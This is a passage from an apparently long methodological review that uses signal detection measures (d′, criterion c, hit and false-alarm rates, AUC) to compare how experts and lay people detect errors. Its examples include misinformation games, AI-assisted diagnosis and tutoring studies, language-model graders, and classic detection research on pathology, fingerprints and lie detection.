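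To show the effect on discernment, Higham and colleagues took true and false items whose distributions peak one standard deviation apart and placed the six criteria in three different ways.

| Placement of the criteria | Mean rating, true items | Mean rating, false items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred and widely spread | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 |
| Moved up, so that high ratings need more evidence | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 |
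| Centred and close together, so that most ratings are 1 or 7 | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 |

The humps overlap equally in all three rows, so discrimination is constant, yet the difference in mean ratings more than doubles. From the first row to the second, ratings fall for both true and false items, but more for the false ones. A researcher who saw this change after a training course would probably conclude that the course had worked.

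A little algebra explains the result. An item's rating is 1 plus the number of criteria it exceeds, so the difference between the means is a sum over the six criteria:

difference = Σ (share of true items above the criterion − share of false items above it).

Each term is largest when its criterion is where the two humps cross, and it shrinks to zero towards either end of the scale. For humps one standard deviation apart, the maximum is 0.38, so six criteria at the crossing point would give a difference of about 2.30. Graders who start out giving high ratings to nearly everything have criteria far below the crossing point. If they become more sceptical, their criteria move towards it and their "discernment" improves, though they are no better at telling true from false. If they become more sceptical still, their criteria pass the crossing point and the apparent gain disappears.

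Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve instead, because it depends only on the order of the ratings, not their numerical values. It varied by only 0.019 across the three placements.

### The dispute over misinformation games

This criticism matters most for Bad News, an online game in which players run a fake-news operation and learn its techniques. Its developers hoped that playing would protect people against real misinformation, as a vaccine protects against disease. In one experiment, players rated seven fake posts and two true ones before and after the game. Ratings fell for both kinds but fell further for the fake posts, which the original researchers took as a sign of better discernment.

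Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data from about 1,200 players. The average AUC did not change significantly (0.82 before the game and 0.83 afterwards), and a Bayesian test favoured no change by about 25 to 1. Their index of response bias rose from 0.11 to 0.25, which means players had become more willing to call any post false. Because only two posts were true, the result depends heavily on which posts the experimenters picked, but the original finding has the same weakness.

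Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had already applied ROC analysis to five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023). When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination but made players call more news false, whether it was true or fake. Like Witt and colleagues, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that a change in response bias does not prove that the criterion moved.

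Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed Bad News, have since responded with four other researchers in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger et al., 2024). They acknowledge that the games might make people unduly sceptical of real news. They added a short exercise in which players rated headlines and learned whether they had been right. In four studies run inside the games, the exercise improved discernment mainly because players recognised more of the real news. The paper still defines discernment as a difference in mean ratings, though it confirms the results with signal detection theory.

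Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including van der Linden, replied more directly in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the analysis rigorous but notes that all the data come from the research group's own studies. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, combining them would not remove it. He also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024) that found more scepticism and no better discrimination. It is still unclear whether the games teach discrimination, but both sides now accept that answering this requires separating discrimination from response bias.

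### Answers chosen because people get them wrong

Researchers often prefer difficult questions because easy ones leave little to measure. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) wrote 32 factual questions with two possible answers each and tested them on 50 people. They kept the 12 questions that fewer than half of the people answered correctly. Another 308 people then answered eight questions each, with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was sometimes wrong. Some of its responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

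The last two columns below treat disagreement with Theta as a flag and use the equal-variance formulas.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | +0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | +0.79 |

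Without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, and d′ was negative. The choice of questions probably explains this. In the pilot, most people had picked the wrong answer to each question, so a wrong response from Theta often confirmed what participants believed. Comparing the four conditions is still fair because they use the same questions. But the negative d′ does not show that people are generally worse than chance at judging AI answers, and Kim and colleagues say that the focus on difficult questions may limit how far their results generalise.

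Selecting answers distorts a comparison more when the selection relies on the judgements of one of the groups being compared. Suppose the sceptical expert and the lay grader see exactly the same evidence in every answer, and a team keeps all 100 right answers but only the 40 wrong ones that the lay grader accepted. If the evidence looks the same on a second reading, the lay grader catches none of the 40, while the expert flags the same 20 as before. The expert's d′ is now 0.25 and the lay grader's is well below zero, although the two were equal on the full set.

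A random sample of a model's real answers avoids this problem. If a study needs harder material, the researchers can have people outside both groups rate the difficulty, then apply the same cut-off to right and wrong answers.

### Gold labels from the same kind of expert

When doctors grade medical answers and other doctors supply the gold labels, H and F measure agreement with the profession. This does no harm if the profession is right, but any shared habit of rejecting good answers will look like skill.

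Suppose that 20 of the 100 right answers are loosely worded and that specialists always reject them. The gold panel also rejects them but makes no other mistakes, so it labels 120 answers wrong and 80 right. The sceptical expert flags all 20, along with 20 other right answers and 80 wrong ones. Judged by the panel's labels, the expert catches 100 of 120 wrong answers and falsely flags 20 of 80 right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.64. If the lay grader flags loosely worded answers no more often than other right ones, the lay d′ is 0.93. With correct labels, both would be 1.09. If the panel's mistakes were unrelated to the expert's, they would lower both scores by about the same amount.

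Shared opinions can have the same effect. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the tendency to accept information that fits one's own views from both discrimination and the overall threshold. If a study's panel and experts belong to the same school of thought, they will tend to accept the same answers because those answers fit their views.

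Recchia and colleagues found that medical labels can be quite uncertain. Their clinicians answered the Adversarial MedQA questions themselves, with internet access and a median of 29 minutes per question, yet each matched the exam's key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered agreed with the key. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. Recchia and colleagues marked these 97 as unreliable and tested AI models on the remaining 222. A comparison of clinicians with lay people should not simply reuse those 222, because at least one clinician had matched the key on each, which gives clinicians an advantage.

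The best labels rest on something other than the profession's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or, in some medical cases, a later biopsy that settles the diagnosis. Where only opinion is available, the panel should include people with different training, and the researchers should check whether the result holds under other reasonable ways of setting the labels. *EduPanel* tried five ways, and the experts' error detection was similar under all of them.

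### Different questions for experts and lay people

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate 90 AI responses to medical questions from an online forum. The physicians scored logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The lay people scored how easy the responses were to understand, how trustworthy they seemed and whether they gave advice someone could act on. The physicians' scores differed clearly between the three AI models, while the lay people rated all three favourably.

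Physicians may have seen differences that lay people missed, but the three models may also have been equally easy to understand, in which case the lay people were right. The wording of a question can also affect how many faults people report. Someone asked to rate potential harm will probably look for problems, while someone asked to rate clarity may not, so two groups with the same knowledge and the same natural threshold could still give different scores. Afolabi and colleagues wanted to know whether professional and lay impressions match, and their data cannot show which group is better at finding errors. A study that compares the groups' ability to find errors should first ask everyone whether the answer is wrong, and leave any other questions for later.

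Selecting cases for analysis can also leave two groups compared on different material. *Beyond AI advice* counts only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, since agreement in the other cases doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. When the AI is right, these are cases that the person first got wrong. Experts make fewer such mistakes, and probably make them on harder cases, so a comparison of experts and lay people using this method would measure their responses to different sets of advice. Researchers would need to restrict the comparison to cases that both groups first got wrong, or include the difficulty of each case in the statistical model.

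### Agreement statistics in place of the two rates

Afolabi and colleagues compared the two groups with Pearson's correlation and measured consistency within each group with the intraclass correlation coefficient. Neither statistic shows who is better at finding errors. Pearson's correlation stays the same if all of one group's scores drop by a point, so it cannot show whether one group is harsher. Experts who share a false belief will agree with one another, so consistency within a group is not evidence of skill.

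Some studies instead measure agreement with the gold labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa still depends on the base rate and the threshold. When 10% of answers are wrong, kappa is 0.25 for the lay grader and 0.16 for the sceptical expert. When 90% are wrong, these values are reversed. The two graders tie, at 0.40, only when 50% are wrong. A study can report kappa to describe how reliable its labels are, but a comparison of skill also needs H and F.

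### A minimal sound design

A simple study can avoid all these faults. Both groups grade the same answers, half right and half wrong, in random order. GPQA Diamond Plus, another of the FindTheFlaws sets, would suit this design well. It contains 191 difficult science questions, each with one right solution and one flawed solution. Each grader could see one solution to each question, with the right and flawed solutions swapped for half of the graders in each group, so that question difficulty affects H and F equally.

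The set has two drawbacks for this purpose. Recchia and colleagues told the specialists who prepared the flawed solutions to make the errors subtle enough to deceive non-experts, so non-experts would probably catch a smaller share of them than of ordinary AI mistakes. The specialists also revised 165 of the flawed drafts but only 45 of the correct ones, which may have left differences in style that graders could notice without finding the error. Adding a random sample of a model's own mistakes and correct solutions would show whether either drawback matters.

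FindTheFlaws includes Python650, a set of 648 programming problems whose gold labels do not depend on expert opinion. About half come with a correct solution and half with a solution whose bug the original test cases confirmed. A study could use the set to compare experienced programmers with beginners. It would be less suitable for comparing people with GPT-4, because FindTheFlaws drew the faulty programs from those whose bugs GPT-4 had missed. Researchers running a study must also define what counts as wrong, because in a third set, based on university-level mathematics and science problems, four of the deliberately corrupted solutions still reached the correct final answer.

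Graders should not know which model or person wrote an answer, because experts and lay people may have different opinions of AI, and a label could shift one group's threshold more than the other's. Graders should also rate their confidence on a scale, so that the ratings yield an ROC curve for each group. The scale should have an even number of points, such as six, so that every rating is also a verdict.

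Both groups should also know the share of wrong answers, or each will work from its own guess. Partway through their project, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% on the earlier questions to 57.6% on the later ones, while the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. The two sets of questions differed, so the announcement may not fully explain the drop. Researchers can also vary the stated share to test a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) tells language models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts they are judging were written by AI, which should move the threshold and leave discrimination unchanged. For three of the models, the researchers repeated the test with the human share stated first, in case the models were reacting to whichever number came first.

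Finally, the researchers should publish a separate prediction for each measure before they collect data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how overseers react to an AI's displayed working, shows how to word them. It hypothesises that more elaborate working lowers d′ and the catch rate, and that longer working makes c more negative and raises the false-flag rate, without necessarily lowering d′. In a comparison of experts with lay people, the mixed-effects model described earlier can test for differences in both d′ and c. To claim that experts are more skilled, the researchers need to find a higher d′, or a higher d_a if the two distributions differ in spread. If they want to claim that experts are only more sceptical, they need to find a lower c and a confidence interval for the difference in discrimination that rules out any advantage large enough to matter. They should decide in advance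 how large that is.

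## Experts and non-experts judging right and wrong AI output

Studies that compare experts with non-experts often ask people to solve a problem, show them an AI system's suggestion, and record their final decisions, rather than asking them to grade the AI's answer. Researchers can calculate both rates from these decisions, but the rates don't mean quite the same thing as a grader's.

### Judging an answer and taking advice

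A grader looks for signs of error in the AI's answer. Someone taking advice usually has their own answer and compares the AI's suggestion with it, so their final decision also depends on how much they trust themselves.

Suppose someone judges whether each of a series of moles is cancerous without looking at the AI's suggestions, and is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is right. They will disagree with 70% of the AI's wrong suggestions and 30% of its right ones. If disagreement counts as flagging an error, the formulas give a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. This d′ reflects only what the person knows about moles.

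Now suppose that the person looks at the suggestions and, in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, accepts the AI's answer over their own. H falls to 35% and F to 15%, which gives a d′ of 0.65 and a c of +0.71. Both measures have changed, although the person knows as much about moles as before. A difference between experts and non-experts in such a study can therefore come from knowledge of the subject, skill at assessing suggestions, or confidence.

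Some studies record an answer before and after the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how an illusion of competence can hinder reliance on AI, does this with logic problems, giving right advice on four of every six. Among its four patterns of reliance, keeping a right answer against wrong advice is "positive self-reliance", and keeping a wrong answer against right advice is "negative self-reliance". A person who never changes an answer will show both, and will look good or bad depending on how often their first answer was right.

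If a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong suggestion and still answer incorrectly. For example, a doctor can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and then give a different wrong one. A study that scores only the final diagnosis will count this as a failure, though the same rejection would be correct if the doctor's task were only to grade the AI's answer.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this hurt their accuracy. The study measured how far people moved their numerical forecasts towards the advice, so it gives no catch rate or false-flag rate. Moving less reduces accuracy when the advice is good, but it would also have protected the professionals from bad advice.

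### Three studies with both rates

Three studies of people with different levels of expertise report enough data to calculate both rates. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave radiologists and other physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, showed trained tutors and lay people GPT-4's judgements of whether a tutor had praised a student well. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how endoscopists used an AI system for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus.

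In the table, disagreeing with the advice counts as a flag. The last column gives the accuracy someone would get by accepting all of the advice.

| Group | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy | Accuracy if they accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube: radiologists | 50% | 10% | 1.32 | +0.65 | 80% | 75% |
| Gaube: other physicians | 38% | 25% | 0.37 | +0.50 | 66% | 75% |
| Chen: tutors | 30% | 18% | 0.40 | +0.71 | 72% | 80% |
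| Chen: lay people | 20% | 11% | 0.41 | +1.03 | 76% | 80% |
| Roser: experts | 33% | 19% | 0.44 | +0.65 | 74% | 85% |
| Roser: non-experts | 37% | 19% | 0.55 | +0.62 | 75% | 85% |

The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from applying the equal-variance formulas to group averages. All six groups have a positive c, so even the experts leaned towards accepting what they were shown. Only the radiologists were more accurate than someone who accepted everything would have been.

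The radiologists were better at telling right advice from wrong, the tutors mainly had a lower threshold, and the expert endoscopists were about the same as their less experienced colleagues.

### Radiologists and other physicians

Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant saw eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice, assigned at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The study can therefore show how people react to an AI label, but not how they handle the mistakes that AI systems make.

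The task is otherwise close to grading. Participants saw the advice before giving their own diagnosis and said whether they agreed with it. Disagreeing with an inaccurate diagnosis counted as correct, no matter what alternative the participant then proposed.

Among the radiologists, 28.3% refuted both pieces of inaccurate advice and 27.5% refuted neither. The remaining 44.2% must have refuted one, so radiologists caught about 50% of the inaccurate advice on average. Among the other physicians, 17.3% refuted both and 41.7% refuted neither, for an average of 38%. Gaube and colleagues report that accuracy was higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, by 40.10% for radiologists and 37.53% for the others. If these are percentage points, radiologists wrongly rejected about 10% of the accurate advice and the other physicians about 25%. The study's regression results fit this reading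 much better than they fit a relative increase.

The radiologists caught more errors and rejected less of the good advice, which is better discrimination whatever the shape of the two distributions. Scepticism can't explain this result, because the radiologists rejected only about 20% of all the advice they saw, compared with 28% for the other physicians. However, radiologists chose the cases and decided the correct diagnoses, so any habits peculiar to the specialty would have counted in the radiologists' favour.

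Two wrong items per person are enough to estimate a group's average but too few to measure an individual's catch rate well, since it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who refuted all the inaccurate advice "Critical Performers" and those who refuted none "Susceptible Performers", but most of the apparent variation between individuals could be luck. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of catching each error, 25% would have caught both and 25% neither, which is close to what happened. If every other physician had had a 38% chance, 14% would have caught both and 39% neither, compared with the actual 17% and 42%.

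Participants also rated the quality of the advice on seven-point scales. On average, radiologists rated inaccurate advice 1.00 point lower than accurate advice, and the others rated it 0.40 points lower. This difference is consistent with the verdicts, but it would be weak evidence alone because mean ratings also depend on how people use the scale.

Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI system. The drop among the other physicians was 0.22 points and not significant. The two groups may not really differ, though, because the gap between the effects is 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.22. The label did not significantly change the diagnoses in either group. Radiologists rated AI advice lower but followed it about as often as other advice, so experts' ratings of AI advice aren't a good guide to their threshold for accepting it.

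### Tutors who overrode correct labels

Chen and colleagues tested 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Everyone took a short course on effective praise, then judged whether tutors' responses to a student were good examples of it. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had set the gold labels. Participants judged 20 responses without help and 80 with a label from GPT-4, which sometimes came with a written reason, highlighted text or both. In each set of 20, four of GPT-4's labels were wrong.

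Across the four conditions with AI help, tutors disagreed with 30% of the wrong labels and 18% of the right ones, while lay people disagreed with 20% and 11%, respectively. The d′ values are nearly equal (0.40 for tutors and 0.41 for lay people), but the tutors' c is lower by 0.32. These estimates are fairly precise because each person judged 16 wrong labels. The 95% interval for the difference in d′ would be about ±0.16 if the verdicts were independent, but the actual interval is wider because each person's verdicts are related.

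Compared with the lay people, the tutors therefore resemble the sceptical expert in the earlier example. They overrode GPT-4 more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, this made them about four points less accurate than the lay people (71.6% compared with 75.5%). At the same override rates, the tutors would have been the more accurate group if GPT-4 had been right less than about 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as under-relying on AI and the lay people as over-relying on it, and a single difference in threshold explains both descriptions.

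Without AI help, tutors reached verdicts that differed from 48% of GPT-4's wrong labels and 25% of its right ones. For lay people, the figures were 46% and 22%. Seeing the labels reduced lay people's disagreements by about half for both wrong and right labels, while tutors' disagreements fell by 37% for wrong labels and 28% for right ones. Neither group dropped their disagreements mainly when GPT-4 was right, so there is little sign that either was assessing the labels. Both groups seem to have had their own opinions and dropped some of them, lay people more often than tutors.

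The tutors' expertise at this task is also doubtful. Without AI help they judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the lay people, and the difference was not significant. Their average age was 22, and the course may have taught the lay people most of what the tutors knew. The study shows that people with professional training can be more willing to override an AI system without being better at the work, but it can't show how more skilled people would have behaved.

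Another problem is that leniency towards tutors raises d′ in this study, because GPT-4 labelled good praise as bad in three of its four errors in each set. A participant who approved every tutor's response without reading it would have disagreed with 75% of GPT-4's wrong labels and 38% of its right ones, for a d′ of about 1, far above either group's. If one group was more lenient, the two groups' equal d′ values could hide a difference in their ability to recognise good praise. Reporting the rates separately for labels of "good" and "bad" would show whether they do.

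### Expert endoscopists and correct AI advice

In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. Roser and colleagues used data from a trial in which 22 endoscopists assessed 96 videos of the condition, with and without an AI system that marks suspicious areas. Four of the endoscopists counted as experts and 18 as non-experts. Specialised pathologists had confirmed every case under the microscope, so the reference labels didn't depend on endoscopists' opinions.

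The published breakdown covers 1,034 decisions. When the AI was right, experts ended with a wrong diagnosis in 46 of 240 cases and non-experts in 119 of 640, about 19% in both groups. When the AI was wrong, experts were right in 14 of 42 cases (33%) and non-experts in 41 of 112 (37%). The difference in d′ is −0.11, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to +0.4 even if all the decisions are independent. The study is too small to show whether experts were somewhat better or somewhat worse than non-experts at telling right advice from wrong.

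Roser and colleagues nevertheless conclude that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. They found that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI was also correct (p = 0.042). The comparison seems to include only decisions that examiners changed when the AI was right. Experts changed 21 of these decisions, five for the worse, and non-experts changed 76, six for the worse, so the result depends on 11 decisions. A chi-squared test on these counts gives the published p-value. Of all the cases in which the examiner and the AI had both been right, experts abandoned the correct diagnosis in 2.7% and non-experts in 1.3%.

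With only four experts, one person could have made most of the five changes. The changes also may not have been reactions to the AI, since the examiners were watching the same video again and may have reconsidered on their own.

The study has clearer evidence about confidence. Experts were more confident than non-experts throughout, regardless of how well they performed. Yet they were only slightly more accurate before seeing the AI's output, getting 71% of the cases right compared with 68% for non-experts. AI help then raised non-experts' accuracy by seven percentage points and experts' by about two and a half. Experts may have gained less because their confidence made them less likely to change their minds.

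In the endoscopy and tutoring studies, experts and non-experts had similar unaided accuracy, and similar d′ when they judged the advice. Gaube and colleagues didn't measure unaided accuracy, but radiologists train to read X-rays, and this is the only one of the three comparisons with a large gap in d′. Three studies can't establish a rule, but they suggest that researchers should check whether their "experts" are better at the task before asking whether expertise helps people catch AI errors.

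### Primary care doctors and lay people judging skin images

Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians caught an AI system's errors while non-experts deferred to it. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments with different tasks.

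In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI's prediction was right for 10 and wrong for two. Some participants also saw an explanation of the prediction. Right predictions raised accuracy by 8.6 to 13.4 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation, and wrong ones lowered it by 14.6 to 21.1 points. Lay people therefore followed the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. These changes alone don't determine H and F, which also depend on how accurate people were before they saw the prediction.

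The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. They could rank up to three possibilities. On average, the AI was right for 9.5 images and wrong for 2.5. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. They also say the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

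Two problems weaken the inference that the physicians caught the errors. First, without AI help, their first choice was correct for only 11.5% of the images. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy there by at most about 11.5 points, while the lay people's accuracy could have dropped much more. Second, a physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis followed bad advice, but their accuracy score for that image stayed at zero.

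The physicians also often failed to put the AI's correct predictions first. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first choices were correct only about 33% of the time after they had seen its predictions. They must therefore have not put the correct prediction first in at least 58% of the cases where the AI was right. Many still listed it lower, since the correct disease was among their three choices for about 60% of the images. Reluctance to put the AI's diagnosis first would also have protected them from wrong predictions, whether or not they could tell which ones were wrong.

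In Zewe's article, Xu attributes the result to clinicians forming their own view of the case and using what they have learned to test the AI's, which exposes faulty explanations. That is plausible for a dermatologist, but clinicians whose own diagnoses are wrong nearly nine times in ten will also reject many correct predictions if they check the AI against those diagnoses.

Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same images as the physicians to compare levels of expertise on one task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. On its own, this pattern suggests that the students had a higher threshold for rejecting the AI's advice rather than poorer discrimination.

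A larger share of the students also counted as "deferential" (p = 0.037), meaning that all their correct answers were on images where the AI was right. But people can meet this definition without deferring to the AI. A physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly has a 78% chance of getting two images wrong without seeing the AI's prediction. The students may have met the definition more often because they knew less dermatology. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had lower accuracy before they saw the AI's prediction (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

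The experiments show that wrong predictions misled lay people, but not whether the physicians had better discrimination or a lower threshold. To show that, the researchers would need to report how often each group adopted the AI's diagnosis when it was right and when it was wrong, rather than how often the final diagnosis was correct.

### Radiologists using language models

A Seoul National University Hospital study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, comes closer to testing how experts handle written AI output. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers interpreted 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model that suggested a diagnosis and gave its reasons. The help came from either GPT-5, which used descriptions written by radiologists and was right 76% of the time, or GPT-4o, which used the images themselves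 and was right 27% of the time. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that readers first worked alone, then received help from one of the two models at random, and chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

Including a poor model is useful here because it supplies many more wrong suggestions than the two per person in the chest X-ray and mole studies. Greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). For example, if less expert readers accepted 60% of wrong suggestions, more expert readers would accept about 45%. AuntMinnie gives no matching figure for how often experts rejected right suggestions, so their higher catch rate could reflect either better discrimination or a stricter acceptance threshold.

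Expertise was also associated with what the researchers call adequate interaction between reader and model (odds ratio 2.06). If this means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, it is evidence that experts discriminate better, because blanket scepticism would have made them reject many right suggestions too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because readers who start out accepting almost everything can make more correct decisions just by accepting fewer suggestions, particularly when one of the models is wrong 73% of the time. The readers also had their own diagnoses from the first session, so an expert who had already found the right answer could reject a wrong suggestion without examining the model's reasoning.

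Another study in *Radiology* found that help from a language model improved accuracy most for inexperienced readers of brain MRI scans and only marginally for expert neuroradiologists. In AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, the researchers note that the model was more accurate when more experienced readers supplied its input. Experts and novices were therefore responding to suggestions of different quality. The experts may have gained little because they ignored good advice or because they already knew most of the answers, and the size of the gain doesn't show which.

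### Specialised models as graders

Developers also use language models as graders. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 142 answers about rare diseases that physicians had scored as failures, giving each model the full case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained on medicine, passed all 138 answers for which it produced a valid score. Two general models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, passed 88.7% and 47.9%, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 56.7%. The medical model's catch rate was therefore zero, and GPT-4o-mini's was about 52%. But the pass rate, which the paper calls the hallucination approval rate, is calculated from failures alone. The medical model may have been unable to tell good answers from bad, or it may have scored good answers higher while passing everything, in which case a stricter pass mark would help. GPT-4o-mini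 may have caught half of the failures through skill, or it may reject half of all answers, including correct ones. The medical model also favoured its own answers, which would make it a poor judge of them even if it could assess other models' answers. Running the same four models on answers that the physicians had scored as correct would give F, and comparing the raw scores for correct and failed answers would give an AUC for each model.

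## What expertise changes in other detection tasks, and what sets the threshold

Few studies of AI output report both rates, but psychologists have long measured them in people who look for cancer cells, compare fingerprints, question suspects or check passports. Experts discriminate much better than novices in some of these jobs, but in others years of practice have brought no clear improvement. In police work, experience seems mainly to have made officers more suspicious.

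### Cancer cells, fractures and fingerprints

In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) tested how well 37 students and 19 pathologists could identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells associated with acute leukaemia. Everyone studied labelled examples and practised with feedback, then judged 600 images of single cells, half of them blasts. The table shows results from the blocks in which participants had five seconds per image and were told to be accurate. A blast is the signal, and "rotations" are periods of training in blood pathology.

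| Group | d′ | c | Blasts identified (H) | Normal cells called blasts (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.45 | −0.07 | 79% | 26% |
| Pathologists with fewer than four rotations | 2.22 | −0.41 | 94% | 24% |
| Pathologists with four or more rotations | 2.73 | −0.16 | 94% | 11% |

The last two columns are approximate. They come from applying the inverted equal-variance formulas, H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c), to the group averages.

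Trueblood and colleagues conclude that expertise raises discriminability (d′) and leaves the criterion (c) unchanged. The gain in d′ is clear, but with only nine or ten pathologists in each group, the study could have missed a real difference in c. The less experienced pathologists identified far more blasts than the students did, with about the same false alarm rate. The more experienced pathologists identified no more blasts than the less experienced ones but made about half as many false alarms, though that difference was too uncertain to confirm. Because the groups contain different people, these results may not show how any one pathologist develops.

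Cutting the time limit to one second lowered d′ by 0.2 to 0.4 in every group, though the drop was significant only for the students. The criterion did not change reliably.

The labelling method favoured the pathologists. Three specialists from the same hospital had classified 840 images, and the researchers used only those on which all three agreed, leaving out images of middling difficulty. High scores therefore partly reflect agreement with senior colleagues on cases where those colleagues agreed with each other.

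*Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023), a study of hip X-rays, has more reliable labels, because the fractures came from patients who had surgery for them. The experts were radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, and the novices were other doctors and medical students rather than students from outside medicine. When 80% of the X-rays showed a fracture, d′ was 1.68 for the experts and 1.29 for the novices, and c was almost the same (−0.07 and 0.00). The true gap in d′ may be larger, because the researchers excluded anyone with an accuracy below 60%, and all ten people excluded from this condition were novices.

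Fingerprint examiners also discriminate better than novices, but their threshold is harder to interpret. In *Holistic processing of fingerprints by expert forensic examiners* (Vogelsang, Palmeri and Busey, 2017), 14 examiners and 15 novices saw a print for 0.8 seconds, then a second print, and judged whether one half of it was the same or had changed. The examiners had a higher d′ and a stricter criterion for answering "same", but the two groups did not differ significantly in log β.

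These results are compatible because the study's criterion is z(1 − F), the threshold t measured from the centre of the hump for changed prints, rather than c. For a person who leans neither way, t is d′/2, so it rises with skill. Vogelsang and colleagues similarly conclude that the examiners were more conservative mainly because their d′ was higher and they had adjusted to it. With 29 participants, though, the study can't show that the two groups had the same β.

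An expert's threshold can also differ from a novice's in a task where the expert has no extra skill. Vogelsang and colleagues describe earlier work by Thompson and Tangen, in which examiners matched prints much better than novices did. But in a test of long-term memory for prints, the two groups discriminated equally well and differed mainly in their thresholds.

### Lie detection

People are poor at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a large meta-analysis, found that people tend to regard others as honest and, on average, correctly classify about 61% of true statements and 48% of lies. With lies as the signal, this gives a d′ of only 0.23 and a c of +0.17.

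In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario a tape of eight suspects who all denied a crime, four of them truthfully. Forty students did the same task, half of them after training in an interrogation method. The investigators discriminated between true and false denials no better than the students, but they were more confident. Training and experience both made people more likely to answer "deceit".

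Eight verdicts give a very rough measure of one person's d′, and the study used only two tapes. But Meissner and Kassin also reviewed earlier research and found the same pattern, which they call "investigator bias".

Two common explanations for why people detect lies so badly are that they rely on the wrong cues and that liars give few valid ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared these explanations in four meta-analyses and found more support for the second. If that is right, the distributions for lies and truths overlap almost completely, and practice can do little to separate them, though it can still change how often an investigator expects a lie.

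Later work on confessions supports the idea that expectations matter. Investigators tended to believe false confessions, but this bias disappeared when they knew that half of the confessions were true. Knowing the base rate corrected their threshold, but their accuracy did not improve and they remained just as confident.

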